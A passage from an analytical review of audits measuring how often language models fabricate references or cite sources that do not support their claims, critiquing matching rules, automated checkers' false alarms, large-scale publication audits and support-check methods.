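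Naser's headline rates, from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, are lower than those figures would suggest. The overall rate for all ten models is 42%, but no weighted average of 55% and 74% can be below 55%. The most likely explanation is a further set of prompts, which gave the model a list of papers and told it to pick five. Based on the numbers of topics and responses Naser gives, these prompts account for about 6,060 of the 15,150 responses, and so perhaps 30,000 of the 69,557 references.

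This matters most for GPT-5-mini. If it picked five papers each time, it copied about 3,000 of its 3,555 references from a list, and its 11.4% rate is weak evidence of what it can recall. Naser suggests that the GPT-5 models may cite only when they are confident. That could also be true, but the pooled rate can't show whether it is.

The matching rule also affects the rates. Naser's software gives up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and classes anything under 80 as hallucinated. If a model cites Harlow and Okoye's paper as "Balance training and falls in old age" instead of "in later life", with the right authors and year, the reference scores about 73 and counts as a hallucination.

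Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it judged 71 of them real. Counting every reference in this band as real lowers the range of hallucination rates across models to 9.3–23.8%, and the combined rate from 42% to 17%. So more than half of the references originally counted as hallucinated are probably real papers.

Naser's control prompt explicitly told the models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a citation. Naser concludes from this that models fabricate references only because people ask for them, but the result doesn't show what models would do when a prompt neither requests nor forbids citations.

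### Prompts about lower-income countries

The finding that hallucination rates exceed 80% for prompts about lower-income countries comes from *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* (Kim, Kipchumba and Min, 2025), a study of 3,451 citations. Naser repeats the finding but credits it to Mugaanyi and colleagues, who compared references in the natural sciences and the humanities. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) credits the right authors but says the finding applies to "certain publication categories" rather than to lower-income countries.

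Kim, Kipchumba and Min asked four models for articles about how people seek, use and share information in ten countries. Each prompt asked for 20 articles with DOIs. The rate exceeded 80% for India and Bangladesh, compared with about 48% for the United Kingdom and 50% for South Korea. "Lower-income" here means India, Kenya and Bangladesh, which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. The study included no low-income countries.

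The rate counts DOIs that failed to resolve in the Crossref registry. Checking only the identifier can reject real papers and pass invented ones. The prompt required a DOI even for papers that have none, and such papers may be more common in some countries than in others. Kim, Kipchumba and Min cite a finding that 45% of references in a Kenyan eye-health journal lacked DOIs. Fabricated references may also often have working DOIs. In Linardon and colleagues' audit, 21 of the 33 DOIs attached to fabricated references led to real but unrelated articles.

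In a study by Mugaanyi and colleagues, as summarised by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-3.5 fabricated 27% of references in the natural sciences and 23% in the humanities, but the rates of invented DOIs were 62% and 89%. A DOI check alone would have made the humanities look much worse. The country study is therefore good evidence that bad DOIs are more common for India and Bangladesh, but much weaker evidence that invented papers are more common too.

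### From one audit to "AI literature reviews"

Comparisons between models are safest when every model gets the same tasks. Naser, *GhostCite* and the country study all meet that condition, as did Walters and Wilder with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) also keeps its 50 computer-science topics fixed, while varying the citation style and the number of references. But even a fair comparison holds only for its own tasks and matching rule. DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick appear in two of these audits:

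| Model | *GhostCite* | Naser, strict rule | Naser, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% |

How Llama compares with DeepSeek depends on the audit and the rule used. In *GhostCite*, Llama's rate is three times DeepSeek's. Under Naser's strict rule the two are close, and under his looser rule Llama comes out slightly ahead.

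The rate also varies between versions of a model, and a newer version can have a higher one. On Naser's prompts, the rate for Anthropic's Haiku rose from 48.8% in version 3.5 to 56.8% in version 4.5, and it also rose under the looser rule. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, though the copied references make the size of that improvement doubtful.

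The effect of search is hard to test. In *GhostCite*, GPT-5's rate rose from 43% to 59% when the researchers switched on search and step-by-step reasoning. But they did this through a reseller's settings, which they warn may not have activated the companies' own search tools.

Szeider's small experiment is cleaner. He gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 real papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked for full references. With ordinary web search, 28% of the references were complete and correct. This rose to 47% with a tool for searching DBLP, and to 83% when the tool also copied the record straight into a file. All 104 papers came from DBLP, which favours the DBLP tools. Even so, "search on" covers set-ups of very different quality, and the depth of the search can vary too.

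In *GhostCite*, varying the number of references requested between 10 and 30 made no consistent difference to the rate. But the prompt never let a model list fewer references when it couldn't produce enough real ones, so the study did not test the option most likely to help.

References that a model repeats across runs are more likely to be real. In Naser's audit, only 28.6% of the references that a model gave in just one of three runs matched a real paper, against 88.9% of those it gave at least twice. *GhostCite* found the same pattern, with real titles recurring far more often than invented ones. These results don't show how much the overall rate varies between runs, since a model could invent five different papers each time and keep the same rate. Linardon and colleagues ran each topic only once, so without knowing that variation, it's impossible to tell whether their 46% for binge eating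 reflects the topic or an unlucky run.

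## Checking existence by software, and false alarms

*GhostCite* and Naser both checked references with software because there were hundreds of thousands of titles, too many to look up by hand. Software applies one rule to every reference, so a flaw in the rule can produce the same mistake thousands of times. The mistake is often a false alarm, in which the lookup fails to find a real reference and the audit counts it as fabricated. In one audit of AI survey papers, false alarms made up the entire headline rate of fabricated references.

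### How an automated lookup works

Most pipelines follow roughly the same five steps:

1. The software extracts the reference list and splits each entry into authors, title, year and so on. This is fairly easy with structured text, such as the LaTeX source files in which many scientists write. It is much harder with a PDF, which records where characters sit on the page but often not where a title starts or ends.
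2. If the entry has a DOI or another identifier, the software retrieves the record it leads to.
3. If there is no identifier, or it doesn't work, the software searches for the title in Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, or in OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two free indexes of the research literature.
4. It scores how closely the best result matches the cited title.
5. It compares the score with a threshold and classes the reference as real, doubtful or fabricated.

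A common score for the fourth step uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − (distance ÷ length of the longer title)

The misremembered title from earlier, "Balance training and falls in old age", is eight edits away from Harlow and Okoye's real one, which has 40 characters, so the similarity is 80%. If a model invents a paper called "Strength training and falls in later life", that title is seven edits away from the real one, out of 41 characters. Its similarity is 83%, so any threshold low enough to accept the misremembered title will also accept the invented one.

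Comparing authors as well can help, but names cause mismatches of their own, through initials, missing co-authors and variant spellings.

As with a hand search, a failed match may only mean that the index doesn't cover the work. Software may also miss a real work because it garbled the title when extracting it or because the search service was down.

### İlter's 17% and the re-audit

*The 17% Gap* (İlter, January 2026) reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced to any source. The papers reviewed research on language models or generative AI and were posted on the preprint server arXiv between September 2024 and January 2026. İlter suspected that their authors had used AI tools but did not test this.

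The software extracted 5,514 references, resolved their identifiers where it could, and searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar for the titles of the rest. It classed 2,259 references as "valid" (a similarity of 85% or more), 536 as "sloppy" (50% to 85%) and 939 as "phantom" (below 50%). The other 1,780, nearly a third, were "unknown".

İlter took the phantom citations as a sign that AI tools behave like "lazy research assistants" that find a real title and then guess its DOI. İlter also calculated that, at that rate, the share of verifiable citations would halve in about 3.7 generations of surveys.

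İlter then repeated the audit from the papers' LaTeX sources and found that all 939 phantoms were false alarms. The second audit found 13 fabricated references out of 9,012 (0.14%), nine of them chimeric. The first pipeline had missed all 13 because it passed them as real, left them as unknown, or never extracted them.

Four faults are visible in the first version's own account of its method:

- Extraction from PDFs damaged the text. The paper's list of "hallucinated" DOI patterns includes 33 that had simply lost their endings, and it names PDF extraction as the likely cause for 29 of them.
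- A dead DOI counted heavily against a reference. The pipeline classed 154 references as phantoms because their DOIs failed, and gave them an average title similarity of exactly 0.0%. A title search nearly always returns something with a few letters in common, so the search probably never ran on these references, or it failed.
- Two indexes were too few for this literature. AI surveys cite code repositories, technical reports and blog posts, which Crossref and Semantic Scholar often lack.
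- The headline counted failed matches as missing works. The paper itself described 737 of the 939 phantoms as real papers with garbled text, and still included them in the 17%.

Only 48 phantoms (0.9% of all references) had no similar title in either index, and the re-audit found that even these were not fabricated.

The phantom rate was flat over the 16 months. İlter interpreted this as an equilibrium between fast AI-assisted writing and slow human checking, but a constant fault in the software would also produce a flat line. Running the same pipeline on surveys from before ChatGPT would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, since a similar rate in those surveys could hardly have come from chatbots. The confidence interval of 16% to 18% does not rule out a software fault, because it covers only sampling error and assumes that the software classified every reference correctly.

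İlter called 17% a likely lower bound. The estimate rose to 26.7% when İlter assumed that 30% of the unknown references were also phantoms.

Even with better extraction and an automatic comparison of authors, the re-audit's software flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. The January PDF, with the old figure in its title, is still in circulation, so a citation of the paper that doesn't specify the version is ambiguous.

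### How often checkers reject real references

*CiteAudit* measured false alarms directly by giving checkers two sets of references that its team had already verified. One combined clean database entries with fakes made by altering such entries. The other came from real manuscripts and included naturally occurring errors. The checkers included general-purpose models and GPTZero, a commercial detection service.

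| Checker | Real references flagged, clean set (of 3,586) | Real references flagged, manuscript set (of 2,889) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 (0%) | 1,379 (48%) |
| GPTZero | 623 (17%) | 1,358 (47%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,364 (94%) | 756 (26%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 511 (14%) | 412 (14%) |
| *CiteAudit*'s own system | 136 (4%) | 149 (5%) |

GPT-5.2 had a perfect record on the clean set but the worst record on the manuscript set, so testing it only on clean entries would have made it look fully reliable.

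*CiteAudit* argues that its artificial set represents the real one well because GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in both. But that comparison leaves out the genuine references, on which GPTZero's false alarm rate nearly tripled. The models' results may be erratic because the models did not always search. When the researchers tried them through web interfaces, even those told to search did not reliably do so. Without searching, a model can only judge whether a reference looks familiar.

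*CiteAudit*'s own system did much better, though its developers also built the test. Even a 5% false alarm rate is high for checking published papers, where usually far fewer than 5% of references are fabricated.

Independent results for free tools are worse. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five of them on 104 references from three documents, after checking every reference by hand:

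| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. "Problem" also covers wrong venues and DOIs, so the middle column doesn't measure how well the tools catch fabrications alone. But the false alarm rates, from 28% to 75%, are too high to be explained by three difficult documents. Badalova and Mayr attribute them to poor extraction from PDFs, gaps in the databases and sensitivity to formatting. İlter's first pipeline had much the same faults.

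The usual remedy is to have people check the references that software flags. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, the researchers started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as fabricated. They counted only references with details they could verify as invented, so 30 is a minimum, and the other 434 may include more fabrications.

### What survives authors and reviewers

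Error rates for chatbot output come from uncorrected text, while audits of published papers measure what is left after authors, and often reviewers, have had a chance to remove invented references. In a survey by *GhostCite*, about 87% of responding researchers said they always verify a reference suggested by AI, even if it looks perfect. *GhostCite* also found invalid or fabricated references in 1.07% of 56,381 published papers.

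Two much larger audits appeared in May 2026. In a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues counted 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical papers published over about three years. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated 146,932 for 2025 alone.

Topaz's team started with the 125.6 million references in 2.5 million open-access papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They kept only the 97.1 million references with a PMID, according to the passage of the letter reposted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. The other 23% were mostly websites, books and reports outside the indexes. According to The Decoder, the team counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

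The 4,046 fabricated references appeared in 2,810 papers. (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (Retraction Watch, 2026) gives the number as 4,406, probably because of transposed digits.) The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, though in one paper 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

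Zhao and colleagues checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and three preprint archives: arXiv, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for the social sciences and law. A search of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex matched 95.1% of the titles. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar, but did not try to identify individual fabrications.

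Some real references still had no match after all this. But the unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, before chatbots could have had much influence. The researchers therefore treated that level as the pipeline's own error and counted only the rise above it:

estimated fabrication rate = unmatched share now − unmatched share before chatbots

A similar baseline would have exposed the fault in İlter's first audit. By August 2025, the estimated rate was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

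### Why the two totals differ so much

The choice of archives explains only a small part of the gap, because both audits covered PubMed Central. Papers there average about 51 references, so Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% means roughly one fabricated reference for every seven papers. Topaz's team found fabricated references in one of every 458 papers in 2025. Affected papers in that audit averaged 1.4 fabricated references each, which works out to about one fabricated reference for every 320 papers. The two estimates for the same archive therefore differ by a factor of roughly forty.

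Much of this probably comes from the PMID filter. A paper that doesn't exist has no PMID of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter Topaz's count only if it carried another paper's number. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article argued that publishers or PubMed Central add most of these numbers, using software that looks for the closest match. If that is right, an invented title gets a number only if it resembles a real one, and is otherwise left out of the count along with websites and books. The commenter had also found a materials-science article with at least nine apparently invented references, some credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith", with DOIs that didn't work. The audit excluded that article because PubMed doesn't index the journal.

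The standard of proof also differs. Topaz's team needed evidence against each reference, while Zhao and colleagues attributed an overall rise to chatbots without identifying which references were fake. *Practical Neurology* reports that the *Lancet* letter's validation estimated precision (the share of flagged references that were fabricated) but not recall (the share of all fabricated references that the software found), so we don't know how many the software missed.

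Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the true total, since Topaz's filter excludes many ordinary fabrications. But their estimate depends on the assumption that the pipeline's own error rate would have stayed flat without chatbots. If authors in 2025 cited more brand-new preprints, datasets and model documentation than authors in 2021, the unmatched share would have risen anyway.

There is some evidence that chatbots caused much of the rise. Unmatched references were more common in arXiv subfields whose abstracts used more vocabulary typical of AI-assisted writing (r = 0.44), and the same pattern held for individual papers. This evidence is not decisive, because fast-moving fields such as computer science may both use AI more and cite more unindexed work.

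The figure of 146,932 is also much too exact, because the arXiv data stop in August 2025 and the total assumes that the trends continued to December. Zhao and colleagues call it very likely a lower bound, because they looked only for invented titles, not spelling or formatting errors. Their Google Scholar rule could also miss fabrications, since it accepted any title that several papers had cited, even if nobody could find the work. But these arguments cover only missed fabrications, and the estimate could still be too high if the baseline drifted upwards.

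Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that matched no real publication and existed only because other papers had cited them. A checker who accepts such an entry will pass a fabricated reference.

The same audit checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Some of the unmatched references were presumably real works missing from the indexes, which authors had no reason to remove. Even so, journals don't seem to catch many fabrications.

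### One conference, two rates

Audits of conference papers disagree too, even about the same conference. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and found at least 100 fabricated references in 51 of them (1.1%), according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed 100 fabricated references from 53 papers at the conference, probably many of the same ones. But *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely fabrications in roughly 5% of NeurIPS papers.

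| Audit | Papers | What had to be true of a reference | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, 2025 | It had a PMID, and its title was in none of four databases | 0.2% |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | GPTZero confirmed it as fabricated | 1.1% |
| *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) | Three computational-linguistics conferences, 2025 | Software flagged it, and a person confirmed it | 2.6% |
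| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | The work did not exist, or its author list was badly wrong | About 5%, with at least two such references |

Russinovich and colleagues call their definition of fabrication conservative, and in some ways it is. They ignored wrong years and venues, small differences in names, and preprints that had since appeared in a journal. When their software, RefChecker, found no match in the bibliographic databases, it also searched the web before classifying the reference. But they counted real titles with largely wrong authors as fabricated, which a narrower definition might not.

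GPTZero's misses alone probably can't explain the difference. It caught 72% of the fakes in *CiteAudit*'s manuscript set, and correcting for a similar miss rate would raise 1.1% only to about 1.5%. RefChecker's false alarms might explain more. It flagged about half of the real references in Badalova and Mayr's test, although many of those flags may have concerned minor details that Russinovich and colleagues exclude. The quickest way to settle the matter would be to check by hand the references that one audit flagged and the other passed.

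The trend over time is more reliable than any of these levels. In *HalluCitation Matters*, the share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* found three fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's SIGCSE conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Each audit compared years within its own records, so a checker that misses a steady share of fabrications would still show them becoming more common.

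### Dead links and invented links

Deep-research tools often cite web pages, which have no central register like Crossref. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) therefore tested whether each link worked and looked up those that failed in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages. They called a failed link stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and hallucinated if it had none. Wu and colleagues had applied the same idea to medical answers.

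Rao and colleagues checked links from two collections. DeepResearch Bench has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, and its stored answers from 23 systems contained 53,090 links. ExpertQA has 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Rao and colleagues put these questions to three models with web search, and the answers contained 168,021 links. They conclude that 3–13% of links were hallucinated and 5–18% did not resolve.

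Those ranges are based on fewer links than the totals include. They come from ten systems in DeepResearch Bench, whose link counts add up to 23,269. For ExpertQA, the main results report only the share of links that did not resolve, which was 8.2% overall. Rao and colleagues also took the ExpertQA links from search records returned by the companies' software. These records can include pages that a model retrieved but never cited, so a dead link there may be a fault of the search engine.

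### Whether "lower bound" is justified

Gaps in the Wayback Machine's archive raise the hallucination rates that Rao and colleagues report, though they cite these gaps as one reason to call the rates conservative lower bounds. If a small clinic publishes a leaflet online, a model cites it, and the clinic later deletes it, the audit counts a real source as invented unless the Wayback Machine saved the page. Counting an invented source as real is much rarer, since the archive can hardly have a copy of a page that never existed, unless a site returned an ordinary-looking page for a wrong address. Rao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that missing copies make the hallucinated count too high, but they list this among the reasons for thinking it too low.

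Another reason concerns links that returned a 403 error, which many publishers use to block automated visitors. The audit did not count these as failures. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample from ExpertQA in a real browser, 99.7% of the 403 pages were live or merely blocked. So the audit was right not to count them, and doing so could have hidden very few invented links.

The same browser check suggests that the main pipeline may overcount hallucinated links. It found that 99.1% of the links that had returned a "too many requests" error led to working sites, as did 52.3% of those with connection errors. The pipeline's stated rule treats both errors as failures, apart from a correction for Reddit in the ExpertQA data. A working page that returned one of these errors and had no archived copy could therefore count as hallucinated.

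Most of the "hallucinated" links may still have been invented. For four of OpenAI's search models, about 109 links failed and the archive had no copy of any of them. Ordinary dead pages would probably have left at least a few copies, so the models most likely invented these links. But a fault in extracting the links could produce the same pattern, as the cut-off DOIs did for İlter. The rates are reasonable estimates, but the true figures could be higher or lower.

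### Whether deep-research agents invent more links

Rao and colleagues also conclude that deep-research agents hallucinate links more often than ordinary models with search (10.7% versus 4.8%). The 10.7% figure pools links from only two agents, and 11,309 of the 15,430 links came from Google's agent.

| System | Links | Did not resolve | No archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
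| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1, ordinary search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordinary search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than the ordinary search models' pooled 4.8% and lower than that of any OpenAI search model in the audit. Google's agent, however, had nearly three times the rate of the same model with ordinary search. The *p* value for the pooled difference is below 10⁻⁵¹, but its calculation treats the links as independent and covers only these two agents.

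OpenAI's agent had more dead links than the search models as a group, 10.1% against 6.8%. About two-thirds of its dead links had an archived copy, which suggests it was citing real pages that had since disappeared. Rao and colleagues suggest it may cite only pages it has opened, while Google's agent may blend addresses from several pages, but they could not inspect either system to check.

### Letting a model check its own links

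Rao and colleagues also turned their link check into a small tool, *urlhealth*. They let three models use it to test their links and replace bad ones before giving final answers to 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These figures leave out the links that the tool could not classify, which made up 10–20% of each model's total. In the browser check, about 11% of such links were dead. The smaller GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept returning links the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still bad. The tool passes any page that loads, even if the page doesn't support the claim.

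## Whether research assistants' claims are supported by the papers they cite

An auditor has to read a cited page to learn whether it supports the sentence that cites it. This check matters most for research assistants, which rarely invent references but can still change a source's meaning when they paraphrase it.

### How a support check works

Suppose a research assistant writes, "Weekly balance classes cut falls among people over 70 by 40%, and the benefit lasts for two years", and cites two papers at the end of the sentence. An auditor would split this into two claims, one about the size of the effect and one about how long it lasts, and pair each with both papers, giving four claim-source pairs. The auditor would then fetch the papers and check whether each one supports each claim.

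Every step involves doubtful cases, and auditors have settled them differently. One question is whether obvious statements need a source. Liu, Zhang and Liang counted every statement about the outside world as needing one, even "The Pope is Catholic". In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues told experts grading statements about human genes to pass background facts that a biology undergraduate would know, even if the cited paper didn't explain them.

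Partial support is harder to judge. Liu, Zhang and Liang accepted two papers that each supported part of a sentence if together they supported all of it. But if one paper supported the whole sentence by itself, they counted a second paper that supported only part of it as an error. Skarlinski and colleagues graded longer statements, sometimes several sentences with two sources at the end. A sentence passed if either source supported it, but one unsupported sentence failed the whole statement. Longer statements therefore fail more often, even if their individual sentences are just as well supported.

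The result also depends on how much of the paper the auditor reads. An auditor who checks only the abstract can miss a misattributed finding, or reject a correct claim because its evidence appears only in the body of the paper, as it does for many findings. For a separate test, Skarlinski and colleagues collected 248 questions about biology papers, designed so that the answer was in the main text but not in the abstract.

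Paywalls can keep both the assistant and the auditor from reading the full text. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes two AI agents that searched for 102 known articles mentioning a weather pattern. One found 42 on the open web and 82 after the researchers logged in to a university library, and the other found 15 and then 79. An assistant that can't open an article may still cite it from the abstract, and an auditor who reads only the same abstract will see nothing wrong. Skarlinski and colleagues excluded statements that their graders couldn't check for lack of access, which is reasonable, but those statements may be the most likely to be wrong.

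### Where the method comes from

Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four search engines in early 2023, and their audit became the model for later support checks. They counted a sentence as supported if an ordinary reader would accept it with "according to the cited pages" in front of it, a test taken from an earlier framework. They put 1,450 queries to each engine, and 34 crowd workers who had passed a qualifying exercise judged the responses. On 250 responses that three workers judged, pairs of workers agreed more than 82% of the time. Perplexity's cited pages fully supported 69% of its sentences, compared with 11% for YouChat. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5%) but the lowest ratings for usefulness, while YouChat had the least accurate citations (63.6%) and the highest ratings. Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, but readers' ratings are clearly a poor substitute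 for checking the sources.

### SourceCheckup

Wu and colleagues automated their audit of medical answers with software called SourceCheckup, which uses GPT-4 as the judge. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a run with five models, 1,200 questions and over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported. Only about 10% of responses from Google's Gemini Pro had support for every statement.

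In one failure, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current in one direction. The cited source discussed only biphasic machines, which send current in both directions and use less energy. The dose may still be right, but a reader couldn't confirm it from that source.

In another, GPT-4 stated that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups. The researchers say the source concluded the opposite and quote its finding that "the assumed equal impact of each criterion lacks support". But that finding seems to be about whether each criterion counts as much as the others, not whether the criteria suit everyone equally, so the source may not address the claim. The source doesn't support the statement either way, but an audit that reports contradictions separately would need to distinguish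 a contradiction from a lack of support.

SourceCheckup counts a statement as supported if any source in the response supports it, so a sentence with the wrong reference can pass because the right paper is cited elsewhere in the response. Checking each citation against its own sentence would probably have produced an error rate above 30%.

The result also depends on GPT-4 as a judge. Stanford HAI reports that it agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This doesn't mean that GPT-4 judges better than a doctor. Suppose that each doctor is right about 90% of pairs and that their mistakes are independent:

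- Two doctors agree on 82% of pairs, because they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%.
- The majority of three doctors is right on 97%.
- A fourth judge, also right 90% of the time, agrees with that majority on 88%.

GPT-4 also reached 88%, so it may have been about as good as one doctor. That is good enough for a large audit, but it could still make a fair number of mistakes.

A model that judges whether sources support a claim may do worse on a harder version of the task. Skarlinski and colleagues used a model to decide whether passages from the literature contradicted a given claim. Experts who read the same passages, without seeing the model's reasoning, agreed with each other on about 76% of claims and with the model on only 60%. The test had just 30 claims, but the result is a reason to validate a model judge separately for each kind of material.

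How often citations support claims also depends on the type of question. In SourceCheckup, 30% of responses from GPT-4 with search were fully supported when the questions were based on a Reddit medical forum. The rate was higher for questions based on the Mayo Clinic's pages and on UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. Liu, Zhang and Liang found full support for 63% of sentences when the question had a short factual answer and 44% for essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. A literature review is more like an essay, so audits that use factual questions probably overstate how well citations would support research assistants' claims in a review.

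### Why whole responses fail more often than statements

Whole responses fail more often as they get longer, just as whole documents do. If each statement independently had a 30% chance of lacking support, the failure rate would be:

share of responses that fail = 1 − 0.7ⁿ, where *n* is the number of statements

| Statements in the response | Responses with at least one unsupported statement |
|---|---|
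| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 94% |

Nearly half of the responses from GPT-4 with search failed, which is the rate this formula gives for responses of about two statements. Medical answers usually contain more than that, so the unsupported statements were probably concentrated in some of the responses. For example, if ten responses have four statements each, and five of those responses contain all 12 unsupported statements, then 30% of statements and 50% of responses fail. This could easily happen, because when a search returns the wrong pages, most of the answer will lack support.

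The response rate is useful to someone who wants to rely on a whole answer without checking it. But an answer with one trivial error counts the same as one with ten serious errors, and a system can improve its score by writing less.

### OpenScholar

The studies above tested general chatbots and search engines. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) present and evaluate their own research assistant for scientific literature. OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word passages, and passes the most relevant passages to a language model. The model drafts an answer, generates comments on the draft, revises it, and then checks the citations against the passages. The team tested this process with GPT-4o and smaller models, including an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained for the task.

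For comparison, the OpenScholar researchers asked GPT-4o to answer without retrieval and list its sources. It invented 78.7% of the papers it cited in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine. The study's abstract gives the range as 78–90%, as does the University of Washington's *In a study, AI model OpenScholar synthesizes scientific research and cites sources* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *Nature*. Both ranges are far above the 20% that Linardon and colleagues found for GPT-4o on mental disorders, but differences in topics and prompts could account for much of the gap.

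OpenScholar with the 8-billion-parameter model cited no invented papers. But its citations are numbers that point to passages in its input, so it has almost no chance to cite a paper that doesn't exist.

Asai and colleagues measured support automatically with a score called citation F1, which combines Liu, Zhang and Liang's precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

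A system with 75% precision and 50% recall scores 60%. The researchers also asked 16 scientists to compare the systems' answers with answers written by experts, on 108 questions:

| System | Citation F1 (out of 100) | Preferred to the expert's answer | Tied | Expert's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 0.7 | 32% | 14% | 54% |
| OpenScholar, 8-billion-parameter model | 42.8 | 51% | 12% | 37% |
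| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 37.5 | 70% | 7% | 23% |

The scientists' preferences are weak evidence about whether the cited papers support the answers' claims. They rated organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, and spent about five minutes on each comparison, which left little time to check the cited papers. In a sample of 59 written explanations, only 9% gave citations as a reason for the choice. GPT-4o without retrieval had almost no valid support for its statements, yet the scientists preferred its answer to the expert's about a third of the time. They also preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to OpenScholar with the smaller model, although the GPT-4o version had a lower citation score.

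Length may also have helped, since OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the experts'. But it can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers shortened 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about the experts' length, the scientists still preferred them or rated them equal 75% of the time.

A score of 42.8 looks poor for a system whose developers say it cites as accurately as human experts. The preprint's main results table doesn't include the experts, but if the claim is right, their answers must also have scored quite low. That would suggest a problem with the measure, which Asai and colleagues acknowledge may be too strict. Human authors often leave a sentence uncited when the citation in the next sentence supports both, but the measure checks each sentence separately and fails the uncited one.

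In the comparison with GPT-4o, Asai's team also used different texts to check each system's citations. They checked OpenScholar's citations against the passages it had retrieved, but GPT-4o's real references against only their abstracts. This favours OpenScholar, though only slightly, because most of GPT-4o's references didn't exist.

### PaperQA2 and Wikipedia

Skarlinski and colleagues had people read the cited sources. They work mostly at FutureHouse, the non-profit that developed the research assistant PaperQA2, and they used it to write Wikipedia-style articles on 240 human genes. They then mixed statements from these articles, which they call WikiCrow, with statements from Wikipedia's own articles on the same genes. Four paid experts graded 375 statements without being told where each came from. After excluding those that the graders marked as not applicable, the results were:

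| | WikiCrow (171 statements) | Wikipedia (169 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Citation accuracy (supported ÷ cited) | 86.1% | 71.2% |

The developers also ran this study, but its design limits how much their hopes could have affected the results. They put all the references in the same format, and they excluded any statements that an expert had graded out of order, so that the experts couldn't pick the easy ones. The experts may still have been able to recognise a language model's prose, and a bonus for grading more than 50 statements by a deadline gave them a reason to hurry.

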